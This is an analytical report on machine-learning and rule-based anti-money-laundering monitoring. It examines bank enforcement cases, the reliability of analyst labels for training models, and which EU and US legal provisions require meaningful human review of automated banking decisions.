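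The penalty only weakly supports the case for personal accountability. It came about six years after the bank started removing the caps, so it could not have changed what happened there. It may have made executives elsewhere more careful, but TD was already neglecting its threshold tests by then and continued to do so until 2022.

At TD, information tended to get lost because people each thought somebody else was responsible. The compliance officer was responsible for US monitoring, but the head of the monitoring technology reported to her superior. She regarded technology problems as outside her supervision, and FinCEN found no evidence that she ever raised this arrangement with the board. In 2020 she regularly received reports flagging companies in a network run by Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty to laundering. She did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives received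 them too, but she was the only recipient.

Branch staff had also noticed Sze, who sometimes deposited more than a million dollars in cash in a day. One employee asked how this was not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Staff sent referrals to the investigations unit, but far fewer than his activity warranted. The team handling these referrals was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager allowed it to tell branches to stop sending referrals about customers it already knew, unless their behaviour changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the deposits.

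These cases count against relying on compliance approval alone. At both banks, compliance executives were among those who held back improvements, because they had to stay within their budgets. A compliance officer's approval of a model's threshold is a useful check only if the officer is free to refuse. The results of below-the-line sampling should therefore go to the board and the supervisor as the testers wrote them, with the number of analysts needed to act on them. That would have made it much harder for U.S. Bank to stop its tests quietly.

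### What a learning model would change

The table sorts the failures by stage. The last column is a judgement, because none of these firms' failures came from a model trained on past cases. The closest case was U.S. Bank's scoring tool.

| Stage | What happened | Who could have acted | With a learning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | TD left out 92% of transactions; U.S. Bank left out non-customers' Western Union transfers | Executives who set budgets and launched products | Same gap, possibly harder to notice |
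| Coding | Five of Coinbase Europe's rules missed matches | Coinbase Inc., which ran the system | Fault harder to trace |
| Threshold | U.S. Bank fitted alerts to its staff | Chief compliance officer | Same temptation, but a better choice of alerts |
| Backlog | TD had 70,000 alerts waiting | Chief anti-money laundering officer | Shorter queue, if the bank keeps its staff |
| Unheeded warnings | Managers at both banks shelved or softened bad news | Senior management | Little change |

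A model cannot score payments it does not receive. At TD, a model might also have made the gap in ACH monitoring look less serious. Its labels would have come mostly from reports on cash and wire transfers, which the bank did monitor, so it could have done well in tests without any ACH data.

A model would have helped TD with the payments it did monitor. TD had no rule that compared customers with their own past behaviour, and it applied the same dollar limits to a one-person business as to a Fortune 500 company. Even a simple model can take a customer's size and history into account.

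Coding faults would probably be worse in a machine-learning model than in rules. Coinbase Inc. could correct five rules, run them again and get a list of what they had missed. A model trained on the same faulty data would have learned to give too little weight to links to criminal addresses, and developers would have to retrain it on corrected data before rescoring anyone. The fault would also be harder to notice than a rule that had stopped raising alerts, because the model would keep raising alerts for other reasons. Drift statistics might not reveal it either. The faults were already there when Coinbase Europe's legal duties began in April 2021, so a comparison with data from that month would have shown no change.

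Quotas are just as tempting with a model as with rules, because the model ranks alerts and reviewers can read only the 500 with the highest scores. If the scores are good, the bank misses less suspicious activity by stopping at 500 than it would with rules. But a manager who is short of staff can also raise the alert threshold from 0.40 to 0.45 and call it tuning, which sounds easier to justify than leaving alerts unread.

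The best argument for using a model is that it can help staff deal with a backlog of alerts. A consultant told TD in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers. A triage model could have sorted the 70,000 waiting alerts and put the most serious first. But a model also needs money for validation and regular retraining, and a bank that won't pay for its existing software to run properly is unlikely to provide it. TD expected to finish upgrading its software in October 2017 but took until December 2019, and at one point it refused a request for more computer memory because of the cost.

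### Are these only the worst firms?

We cannot infer from three enforcement cases how many banks cap their alerts, because such cases are a biased sample. Authorities punish the firms with the most serious failures, and a settlement describes those failures but omits the thousands of alerts that analysts handled well.

Some evidence suggests that staffing is better in Ukraine. For *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024) interviewed seven managers at Ukrainian commercial banks, two at the central bank and three at software companies in September and October 2022. They report that all the Ukrainian banks surveyed had enough staff to handle risky transactions. The banks mostly used rules and simple models, such as logistic regression, for this work because the law changes often and their own IT staff can adjust simple systems quickly.

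This is only partly reassuring. The interviewees were senior managers responsible for their banks' AI systems, and Turksen and colleagues give no figures for alerts, analysts or waiting times. U.S. Bank's managers, for example, would have been unlikely to tell an interviewer about their quotas. Simple rules can also be hard to change in practice. TD employees proposed changes for years, and their superiors turned them down.

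Punished firms may also be less unusual than they look. According to a figure cited by Turksen and colleagues, over 90% of European banks received a fine for anti-money laundering offences within a decade. Even if that is right, it does not show that understaffing is normal, because a bank can also be fined for poor identity checks or late paperwork.

Luck also affects which firms end up in the sample. U.S. Bank's caps lasted until a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence of them in 2014. TD did not discover that five of its employees were helping launderers until police arrested one of them in 2023. Other banks may have similar problems that nobody has found, especially banks that never test below their thresholds and so have no damaging results for examiners to find.

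Supervisors could find out how common these failures are before a scandal by asking every large bank for its monthly alert numbers, its number of investigators, the share of below-threshold samples that led to a report, and what the bank changed as a result. If alert numbers stay flat for years while the bank grows, or if sampling stops soon after it starts finding cases, examiners should ask why.

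## Are analysts' decisions reliable enough to train and test models?

U.S. Bank's analyst closed the alert on the Tucker account while the cash withdrawals were still unexplained. If the bank had later trained a triage model on its old alerts, this one would have been labeled "no report", just like one closed after an analyst had seen a notary's inventory. The model would have learned from both alerts that such customers are innocent.

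Analysts' mistakes also distort testing, because developers test models on past decisions. Suppose that 500 of last year's alerts deserved a report, and that analysts reported 450 of them and wrongly closed 50. Model A keeps open the 450 that analysts reported and closes the other 50. Model B keeps open 440 of the reported cases and 45 of the wrongly closed ones. Measured against the analysts' decisions, A's recall is 100% and B's is 98%, but their true recall is 90% and 97%. The bank would choose A, the worse model, because A repeats the analysts' mistakes.

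### What each label records

The Dutch Banking Association lists three labels that banks use: whether an analyst escalated the case, whether the bank filed a suspicious activity report, and whether it ended its relationship with the customer. It says there is no gold standard, and that labels from later in the process are not necessarily more accurate.

| Label | What it records | Why it can mislead |
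| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation | An analyst wanted a closer look | The driving instructor counts as a positive case, although the senior analyst cleared her |
| Report filed | The bank could not dispel its suspicion | Nobody has proved a crime |
| Account closed | The bank no longer wanted the customer | The customer may have been merely unprofitable or difficult |
| Conviction | A court found the crime proved | Convictions are rare and come years later |

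An insurer's records show how much one label can cover. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, studied 148 claims that the Norwegian insurer Fremtind had refused and reported for suspected laundering. They found no prosecution for laundering in public court records. In one case, a damaged sports car worth about $80,000 had an altered chassis number, and its electronics matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a man claimed for a $2,000 television that a company he was associated with had bought, and he could not document how it had become his. Both cases have the label "laundering", but the evidence for the first is far stronger. (The lack of prosecutions does not clear either customer, since the police may not have had the time or the evidence.)

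A label's meaning can also change over time. Fremtind's staff used the code for unresolved fraud investigations more often over the years, and Goldar and colleagues warn that the number of investigated claims may reflect staffing or pressure from regulators. A model could then learn to recognise busy years instead of suspicious claims. To reduce this risk, the researchers removed legitimate claims from periods with few investigations. Dutch banks face a similar problem in July 2027, when they switch from filing "unusual" activity reports to "suspicious" ones. If analysts then stop reporting some borderline cases, the label "report filed" will cover a narrower range of cases than it did in 2026.

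Public data does not solve the problem. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), public datasets typically label cases as suspicious or not, so researchers have to assume which alerts an analyst would dismiss, monitor or escalate.

### Customers nobody reviewed

A bank learns whether a customer is laundering money only if it examines that customer, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 customers, including 100 launderers. Reviewers examine a random half of group A and a random tenth of group B, and recognise every launderer they see. They would find about 50 launderers in group A and about 10 in group B.

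If developers label everyone else innocent, the share of customers labelled as launderers is

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{reviewed}) \times P(\text{launderer} \mid \text{reviewed})$$

This is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% for group A and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% for group B. A model trained on these labels rates group A as five times as risky as group B, although the two are equally risky.

The bank has time for 6,000 reviews a year. If it divides them in proportion to last year's finds, it again reviews 5,000 customers in group A and 1,000 in group B, and again finds 50 and 10, so each year's results seem to confirm the model. If it instead gives priority to the highest scores, it might review 5,900 customers in group A and 100 in group B, find 59 and 1, and conclude that group A is 59 times as risky as group B. If group A consists of customers born abroad, this feedback loop also makes discrimination worse.

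The bank can correct the error by dividing the number of launderers found by the number of customers reviewed, which gives 1% for both groups. But this works only if reviewers chose customers at random within each group. If they reviewed the 1,000 in group B because cashiers had reported them, the bank would learn little about the other 9,000.

Researchers do not always make this correction. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of 335 suppliers to a company on trial for money laundering. Investigators had identified 23 as colluders, and the researchers treated the rest, whom nobody had investigated, as innocent. They hoped the model would expose any hidden colluders by "misclassifying" them. That might work for a colluder who behaves like the 23, but not for one who uses a different method. At Fremtind, 99.9% of claims go through without an investigation and count as legitimate.

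Too many alerts can have the same effect. Nahimana and Gaba describe a hypothetical Rwandan payment system whose rules raise about 533,000 alerts a day. They assume 20 minutes per alert and six hours per shift, so reading every alert would take almost 30,000 analysts. They point out that analysts would have to pick alerts arbitrarily, which biases the selection of cases. A model trained on those cases would learn how analysts pick alerts, along with any signs of laundering.

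### Do analysts agree with each other?

If two analysts decide the same alert differently, at least one label is wrong. The simplest measure is the share of alerts on which they agree, but this can look high merely because most alerts are false. Researchers therefore often use kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

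Suppose two analysts review the same 1,000 alerts and each reports 50, but they have only 15 of those in common. They agree on 93% of the alerts, but two people who each reported a random 5% would agree on 90.5% on average, so kappa is only about 0.26.

There seems to be no published figure for how often bank analysts agree on real alerts. The nearest evidence comes from *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), in which a junior and a senior anti-money laundering practitioner and a language-technology researcher rated 28 pieces of reasoning written by language models. On one step, their agreement was only slightly above chance (kappa = 0.10). This is partly because the researcher applied a different standard, but the junior practitioner passed 27 of the 28 and the senior passed 19, so the two practitioners disagreed on at least eight. The sample is tiny, and the raters were not deciding alerts.

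In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), pairs of clinicians in one group gave the same answer to a question about a model's alerts in 61–73% of cases (kappa 0.23–0.45). Bank analysts might agree more often than these clinicians because they can ask the customer for documents, or less often because they seldom find out whether they were right.

Agreement between analysts would not prove that they were right either. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, asked experts and novices to judge descriptions of real transactions, some of which had led to a conviction for money laundering. The novices were right slightly more often. Both groups were overconfident, the experts slightly more so, and both preferred wrongly suspecting someone to missing a launderer. The test left out the parts of an investigation where experience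 may help most, such as deciding what to ask a customer, and the lack of a conviction doesn't prove innocence. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a senior analyst's decision is correct.

Analysts at the same bank may also agree because they follow the same manual. In *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues report a survey of 1,497 experts, which suggests that experts often rely heavily on their organisation's framework. If that framework neglects trade payments, a whole team can make the same wrong decision about them.

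### Filing to be safe

Banks file some reports defensively, mainly to protect themselves. According to Goldar and colleagues, a 2019 review by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found that institutions do this when they lack clear feedback.

The incentive is easy to see. Suppose an unnecessary report costs a bank *c*, failing to file a necessary one costs it *L*, and the customer is a launderer with probability *p*. A bank that cares only about its own costs will report whenever

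$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a report takes 20 hours of work and the expected penalty for missing one is equivalent to 400 hours, the bank will report anyone with more than a 5% chance of being a launderer. Up to 95% of the customers just above that threshold could be innocent, but they get the same label in the training data as an obvious launderer. The model will then give similar customers high scores, and analysts will have another reason to report them.

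It is hard to say how many reports are defensive, because the law also requires banks to report when they are unsure. Fremtind could not rule out a problem with the television, so the law may have required its report. "Report filed" is therefore a reasonable label for a model meant to predict what the bank has to report, but a worse one for a model meant to find criminals. Goldar and colleagues similarly distinguish complying efficiently from reducing crime.

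### What authorities tell banks

Banks could correct their labels if the authorities told them which reports were useful. The newest official figure is that US tax investigators made 3.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, which doesn't show how many reports were useful. Goldar and colleagues cite the US Government Accountability Office's 2024 review for the view that the overall impact of US reporting is still difficult to assess. The best-known European figure dates from 2017, when Europol reported that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further.

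Financial intelligence units do publish general feedback, such as descriptions of new laundering schemes, which the Dutch Banking Association recommends using to improve models. The EU's 2024 anti-money laundering directive requires the units to give banks feedback at least once a year on matters such as the quality and timeliness of reports, but not on each report. Such feedback can help a bank write better reports, but developers cannot learn from it whether the café owner was a launderer.

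Feedback on every report would be expensive. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 2.2 million reports that US banks and credit unions filed in 2025 would take about 200 full-time staff. Investigators also have to keep their cases secret, and a report may only become useful years later, when someone connects it with another bank's.

Even complete feedback would not produce perfect labels. If the police ignore nine reports in ten because they are short of staff, the customers in those reports are not necessarily innocent. Developers who labelled them innocent would repeat the mistake of treating unreviewed customers as innocent.

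### When imperfect labels still help

A common reply is that a model only has to put the more suspicious customers first, and that even poor labels may be good enough for this. Under one condition, that is right. Suppose analysts report a deserving case with probability *r* and an undeserving one with probability *f*, whatever the customer's features *x*. Then

$$P(\text{report} \mid x) = f + (r - f)\,P(y = 1 \mid x)$$

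As long as *r* is larger than *f*, ranking customers by their chance of getting a report gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of deserving one, even though the probabilities differ. With *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.02, a customer with a 40% chance of deserving a report gets one 33% of the time, and a customer with a 10% chance gets one about 10% of the time.

A model can rank customers in the wrong order if analysts recognise some crimes better than others. Suppose analysts report 90% of the cash cases that deserve a report but only 40% of such trade cases. Allowing for a few mistaken reports, a trade customer with a 50% chance of deserving a report will get one 21% of the time, while a cash customer with a 30% chance will get one about 28% of the time. The model therefore learns to rank the cash customer first. Selective review also distorts the ranking, because a launderer whom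 nobody reviews cannot be labelled correctly. Labels are often good enough for ranking if their mistakes are spread evenly, but mistakes concentrated in one group or crime can make them less reliable than they look.

Goldar and colleagues provide evidence that imperfect labels can help. They trained one model with only Fremtind's laundering reports as positive labels, and another that also counted 1,582 fraud cases and 1,800 unresolved fraud investigations as positive. They then measured the share of reported laundering cases that fell within the highest-scoring 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, and averaged the three shares, counting the 4% figure twice. The extra labels raised this average from 53% to 65%. A random ranking would have averaged about 4%.

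The benefit may shrink as a firm collects more cases. In the earliest test period, when only 32 reported laundering cases were available for training, the extra labels raised the average from 46% to 57%. In the latest period, with 119 cases, they raised it from 66% to 67%. Each period had only 29 laundering cases to find, so these differences are uncertain.

This test shows that the model could find cases like those Fremtind had already reported, but not whether it would find launderers Fremtind had never investigated. Researchers can test that with simulated payments, because they know who the launderers are. In *AMLgentex*, Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 accounts, of which 1,850 were involved in laundering, and found that models got worse as the share of labelled accounts fell. Their software can also add mistakes to the labels, so a bank could test how well its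 own type of model works with different numbers of mistakes before relying on it.

### Better labels and what they cost

Reviewing randomly chosen customers is the most direct remedy for selective labels. In the example, suppose analysts investigate 500 random customers from group B, which would take 375 hours at 45 minutes each. They would find about five launderers on average, whereas the model's estimate of 0.1% implies 0.5. The chance of finding at least three is about 88%, compared with about 1% if the model were right. A small team would therefore probably detect the error within a few weeks.

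This works because one in 100 customers in the example is a launderer. In real monitoring, suspicious cases are so rare that the Dutch Banking Association says simple random sampling is often impractical for models that generate alerts. A reasonable compromise is to reserve some random reviews for the groups and products that analysts have examined least.

Second reviews help with a different problem, which is that analysts make mistakes on the cases they do read. The second analyst must not know the first one's decision, or they may simply agree with it. Suppose two analysts independently review the same 1,000 alerts. Each reports 40, and 32 of these are the same. The first analyst found 32 of the second's 40 cases, or 80%, so we can estimate the total number of deserving cases as

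$$\frac{40 \times 40}{32} = 50$$

Together the two analysts found 48 cases, so there are probably about two that neither found. The extra review takes 750 hours. The estimate assumes that the analysts reported no innocent customers and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both learned from the same manual to ignore trade payments, they will miss the same cases, and the estimate of missed cases will be too low. The bank could ask an analyst from another team, or an outside specialist, to do some of the second reviews.

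When two analysts disagree, a third can decide. *RiskTagger* (2025), which tests a system for labelling cryptocurrency accounts, uses a majority vote among people as its standard because judgements about laundering are subjective. A bank that uses majority votes should also keep the individual votes. A two-to-one decision is weaker evidence than a unanimous one, and developers can give it less weight in training.

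Active learning means choosing the cases whose labels would teach the model most. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Construction of a Human-Machine Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering System*, combine two measures. One estimates how much a new label would change the model's settings. The other is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$U(x) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the model's estimated probability that the case is suspicious. An alert with *p* = 0.5 has an entropy of 1, and one with *p* = 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08. Analysts label the highest-ranked cases, developers retrain the model, and the process repeats.

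In tests on 53 million past transactions, Gu and colleagues found that accuracy improved with more labels, but the gains tapered off. This suggests that a bank can get much of the benefit from a modest number of well-chosen cases. However, the paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its labels came from archived cases and expert reviews, so any mistakes in those sources also affect the test results.

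Active learning can also worsen the selective labels problem. The model in the example wrongly gives group B's customers very low risk scores, so its predictions for them have low entropy and analysts rarely see them. Analysts instead see difficult cases, on which they are probably more likely to disagree. A bank could spend, for example, 70% of its labelling time on cases chosen by active learning and 30% on random ones, and use only the random ones to estimate what the model misses.

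The cheapest remedy is to record how each label was reached. Besides the outcome, the bank can store whether the analyst only read the file or also contacted the customer, whether any question went unanswered, and whether the case came from an alert, a referral or a random sample. Software can fill in much of this from the case system, which saves time and makes it harder for an analyst to exaggerate how thorough a review was. Developers could then exclude an alert like the one on the Tucker account from the training data, or send it back to an analyst to finish.

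## Which decisions does the law reserve for a person?

The law reserves some kinds of decision for people, so a bank could not hand every decision to a model, even if the model made fewer mistakes than the analysts who labelled its training data. Suppose the driving instructor cannot explain €35,000 of her cash. The bank has to decide whether to close the alert, whether to report her, whether to restrict or end her account, and whether to check her more closely from now on. These are separate decisions in law, although one employee might make all four.

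The EU column of the table describes the position from 10 July 2027, when the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation begins to apply.

| Decision | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing an alert | No express duty of human review; draft guidelines limit which alerts software may close | No express duty of human review |
| Filing a report | The compliance officer sends it; no express duty to review each one | The bank must report; examiners look for a final decision-maker |
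| Refusing or ending a customer relationship | Meaningful human intervention | No general duty of human review |
| Blocking a payment or restricting an account | Unclear | No general duty of human review |
| Raising or lowering a customer's level of checks | Meaningful human intervention | The bank must keep its picture of the customer up to date; no rule on who decides |

The US entries contain little because US law mostly regulates the bank's programme as a whole. The rules do not require a person to approve each report. The idea of a final decision-maker comes from the FFIEC's manual for examiners, which is not law. Federal law also gives no general right to have a person review an automated decision. The April 2026 guidance on model risk is not binding, and under FinCEN's 2026 proposal a bank would be assessed on its programme rather than on individual decisions.

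### What Article 76 covers

The main EU provision is the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the new regulation. It lets banks adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, on three conditions:

- The systems may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning the checks on who customers are and what they do with their accounts.
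- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report to the financial intelligence unit.

The law requires human intervention in decisions to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (one for somebody who is not a regular customer), and to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence. This list does not include closing an alert or filing a report.

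The Dutch Banking Association reads the list more widely in its white paper, including decisions related to profiling and the blocking of transactions. Article 76, however, mentions profiling only as one kind of automated process that a bank may use, so a bank that profiles a customer and then does nothing has not taken any of the listed decisions. The article also mentions refusal only for occasional transactions, so it does not clearly cover a blocked payment from the instructor's existing account.

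One argument for the wider reading is that the narrower one would give a stranger who wants to make a single €2,000 payment more protection than a customer of ten years, which would be odd. But a duty to have a person approve every block in advance would be hard to meet, because banks in the euro area must complete instant payments within ten seconds. A workable compromise would be to let software stop a payment and have a person review it soon afterwards. But a court might well treat a block that lasts for weeks as a refusal to maintain the relationship, since a customer who cannot use an account has in practice lost it.

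It is also unclear whether "maintain" belongs with "refuse" in the phrase "to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship". If it does, a decision about an existing customer needs a person only when the decision is to end the relationship. If it doesn't, a decision to keep a customer needs a person too, and somebody could argue that a model's closing of an alert counts as such a decision. That seems a stretch for the café's festival deposit, because the bank never considered dropping the café. The argument is stronger when the bank has opened a review to decide whether a customer should stay.

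The condition on data has received less attention but could cause problems for triage models, which usually use "report filed" as their label. The rules on reporting are in a different chapter of the regulation from those on due diligence, so on a strict reading a bank could not use its own past reports as data for a system that produces decisions. Legislators probably did not intend this, since it would rule out much of the supervised learning that banks already do, but a bank's lawyers should settle this before July 2027.

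The duty may require the most work for changes in the level of checks, which can be far more frequent than account closures. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and each month a model proposes moving 1% of them to a higher or lower level. At five minutes each, reviewing those 10,000 changes would take 833 hours a month, or about five full-time employees. At 45 minutes each, it would take about 47 employees. The duty also applies to reductions, so a bank cannot let the model relax checks on low-risk customers automatically.

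Three technical standards from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will also affect what counts as one of these decisions. AMLA announced on 1 October 2026 that it had finalised them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements*, they cover when banks must carry out due diligence, what it must involve and how groups of companies organise their controls. One of them distinguishes business relationships from occasional transactions, which many firms now do by their own methods. That distinction determines whether refusing a single payment falls under Article 76. The European Commission still has to adopt the standards, and they should apply six months after they enter into force.

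### Closing alerts and filing reports

Article 76 does not settle whether software may close alerts. AMLA's draft guidelines of 3 June 2026 would permit automatic closure only if automated analysis shows no suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator, according to Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft Guidelines On Ongoing Monitoring Under Article 26(5) AMLR*. AMLA expects to publish the final version in the last quarter of 2026.

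How strict this is depends on whether the rule that raised the alert counts as an indicator of risk. If it does, software could almost never close a rule-based alert, because the rules only flag activity that the bank considers unusual. It is more sensible to read the analysis as including the triage model's result. The café's deposit broke the €10,000 rule, but the model compared it with deposits from earlier festivals and found nothing unusual.

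Even on that reading, a low score might not be enough to close an alert without an analyst. A model could give 0.004 to an alert about a transfer to a high-risk country because most such transfers are innocent. The transfer would still carry a material risk indicator, so a bank should send it to an analyst whatever the score. The draft also poses a problem for a bank that expects its model to close 15 cases that deserve investigation among 6,000. The bank could reply that none of the 15 looked suspicious to the system at the time, but an examiner might object that the bank had expected such cases to be there.

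The Dnews article *Banks, Lawyers and Accountants Face New Compliance Burden Under EU AML Rules* suggests a broader principle, reporting that AMLA wants technology to complement human oversight, not replace it. Random checks of closed alerts would satisfy that principle without anyone having to read every alert.

EU law gives the compliance officer the task of sending reports, but this is not quite a duty to examine each one. The exception for reports in Article 76 suggests that its drafters thought an automated process might produce some of them. This remains hypothetical in the Netherlands. The Dutch Banking Association says automatic filing may come in future, and thinks it would make human oversight more important because of the effect on individuals.

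AMLA's draft report templates could make automation easier, since software can fill in a standard form more reliably than it can infer each national unit's requirements. A common format does not change who has to send the report, however. Mondaq's *Horizon Scanner Finance* (2026) gives 30 November 2026 as the deadline for sending the final format to the Commission.

### When a signature counts as human intervention

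Data protection law already limits automated decisions, and those limits will continue to apply. Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* explains that the new regulation supplements the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and does not create a separate regime. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Losing a bank account would normally meet that test, but being the subject of an alert that an analyst closes the next morning would not.

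Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the customer has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision (wording reproduced in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). The customer has to invoke these rights. Article 76 goes further for the decisions it lists by requiring a person to intervene even if the customer never learns that there was something to contest.

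In December 2023, the European Court of Justice widened the idea of an automated decision in a case known as SCHUFA, after the German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score, and she wanted to know how the company had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have said that it decided nothing and the lender did not know the method.

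The judgment matters most directly to banks that buy customer risk scores from a vendor. If a bank almost always drops customers whom the vendor rates above 95, the vendor may be the one making the decision. A bank that builds its own model cannot attribute the decision to another company, but the same question arises about whether the model or an employee is deciding, because an employee who confirms every recommendation adds little to it.

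European data protection authorities have guidance on when human involvement is real. According to *Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, a software vendor's guide that restates it, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, have access to all the relevant data, review the output before the decision takes effect, and not follow the recommendation as a matter of course.

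A bank can check the first three from its procedures. If an employee confirms 300 account closures in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, which is not enough time to read a notary's inventory, let alone ask for one. If her screen shows only the score, she also lacks the relevant data. Neither arrangement should count as meaningful oversight, even if her job description gives her full authority to disagree.

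It is harder to establish whether the reviewer routinely follows the model. An approval rate of 99% proves little, because the model may be right 99% of the time. A better test is to plant cases in which the customer's file plainly contradicts the model's recommendation. If she confirms nine out of ten of those recommendations, the bank has good evidence that the score is determining the decision. As in Bono's phishing experiment, reviewers who are free to overrule the software may still accept many of its mistakes.

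Article 76 also requires the intervention to ensure that a decision is both accurate and appropriate. An employee might correctly confirm that the instructor deposited €47,000 in five instalments without asking whether closing her account is a reasonable response. To meet both requirements, the employee needs to be able to choose a milder measure, such as asking for documents or limiting cash deposits for a month.

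### Why the AI Act's duties mostly do not apply

Most of the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The Dutch Banking Association holds that anti-money laundering systems are outside this category because they are not on the Act's list. CFOtech UK reported that they are high-risk, in an article quoting an executive at ThetaRay, a software company, who warned that failing to adopt AI would become a compliance weakness.

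The white paper's reading is better. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and certain systems used by or for law enforcement authorities. It does not mention a bank's monitoring for money laundering. A bank is not a law enforcement authority, although its reports may end up with one. But if a bank reused its monitoring score to decide who gets a loan, that new use could make the system high-risk.

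Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The white paper, published in August 2026, still describes anti-money laundering systems as outside the high-risk category.

The Dutch Banking Association sees no gap in protection here, because the GDPR and the new regulation have their own safeguards and banks already follow many of the AI Act's principles voluntarily. Brewczyńska (2026), however, finds in *Combatting financial crime with AI* that legislators drafted the AI Act and the new regulation in parallel with little coordination, and that the two fit together poorly on what counts as an AI system, how risky it is and what human oversight means. In her analysis, this may reduce the human rights protection the AI Act gives people.

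Article 76 requires "meaningful human intervention" in particular decisions but does not define it. The AI Act gives more detail about the "human oversight" it requires throughout a high-risk system's use. For example, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. A bank that had an employee confirm every account closure without preparing her to do any of this would clearly breach the AI Act if the system were high-risk. Whether it would also breach Article 76 depends on how a court interprets "meaningful".

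The AI Act generally does not treat simple if-then rules written by people as AI, but Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation covers automated processes as well as AI systems. The duty to have a person intervene therefore also applies when a fixed rule ends an account. This is better for customers, since the kind of software used makes no difference to them.

Voluntary standards protect customers less than the white paper implies, because customers cannot enforce a principle that the bank adopted by choice, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the bank follows it. But classifying these systems as high-risk would add documentation for models that mostly raise alerts for people to read. It would be better for AMLA to define meaningful intervention, perhaps by adapting the AI Act's list of what an overseer must be able to do.

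### Two court cases about bunq

Two judgments about the Dutch online bank bunq come up often in this debate and are easy to confuse. In the 2022 case, bunq and its supervisor disputed whether the bank could use its own methods to check customers. The 2024 case was between bunq and a customer who wanted to know why it had investigated him.

In 2019 the Dutch central bank, DNB, ordered bunq to change how it established what customers wanted an account for. bunq gave each new customer a standard profile based on data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions* gives the example of a customer aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and has a balance of at most €10,000. DNB did not accept that giving everyone the same profile established the purpose of each account. In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal decided that the law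 did not prescribe a method, and that bunq could monitor payments against these profiles.

But the tribunal agreed with DNB that bunq had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from and had not handled politically exposed persons (such as ministers and their families) correctly. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds that bunq failed to establish who ultimately owned some customers. DNB later fined bunq €2.6 million for shortcomings between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* lists bunq's November 2025 appeal as the latest step.

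The 2022 judgment supports banks' freedom to choose their technology, but it did not decide how much of the work a person must do. The 2024 judgment is more relevant to that question. According to A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*, bunq's monitoring system flagged a payment, and the bank asked the customer to document his income. It blocked his accounts before the deadline, then unblocked them on the day he sent the documents. He asked for the reasons behind the investigation and for the logic of what he assumed was an automated decision.

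In September 2024 The Hague District Court refused a bunq customer's request for more information about the bank's investigation and the system that had flagged his payment. The system had flagged it without human involvement, but bunq explained that its employees had then decided what to do and carried out the investigation. The court therefore found no automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and bunq did not have to disclose how the system worked. Nor did bunq have to give further reasons for the investigation, because its interest in preventing crime outweighed the customer's interest in knowing them. The court noted that he knew a payment had started the investigation and could see all his payments. bunq had also given him other data, including his risk score.

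The distinction between flagging a payment and acting on it is sound. If every alert counted as an automated decision, a bank would have to explain its model to everyone whose payment it flagged, including launderers. But as A&O Shearman describe the judgment, the court relied on bunq's account of who took the decisions, and they do not mention any examination of how closely employees followed the flag. That is the harder question after SCHUFA, because employees who block an account every time the system flags a payment may not be deciding anything.

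The campaign group Privacy First objects that bunq did not have to account for blocking a customer without good reason. That is a fair complaint about the outcome, but the court was ruling on access to data. Whether a bank owes compensation for a wrongful block is a separate question.

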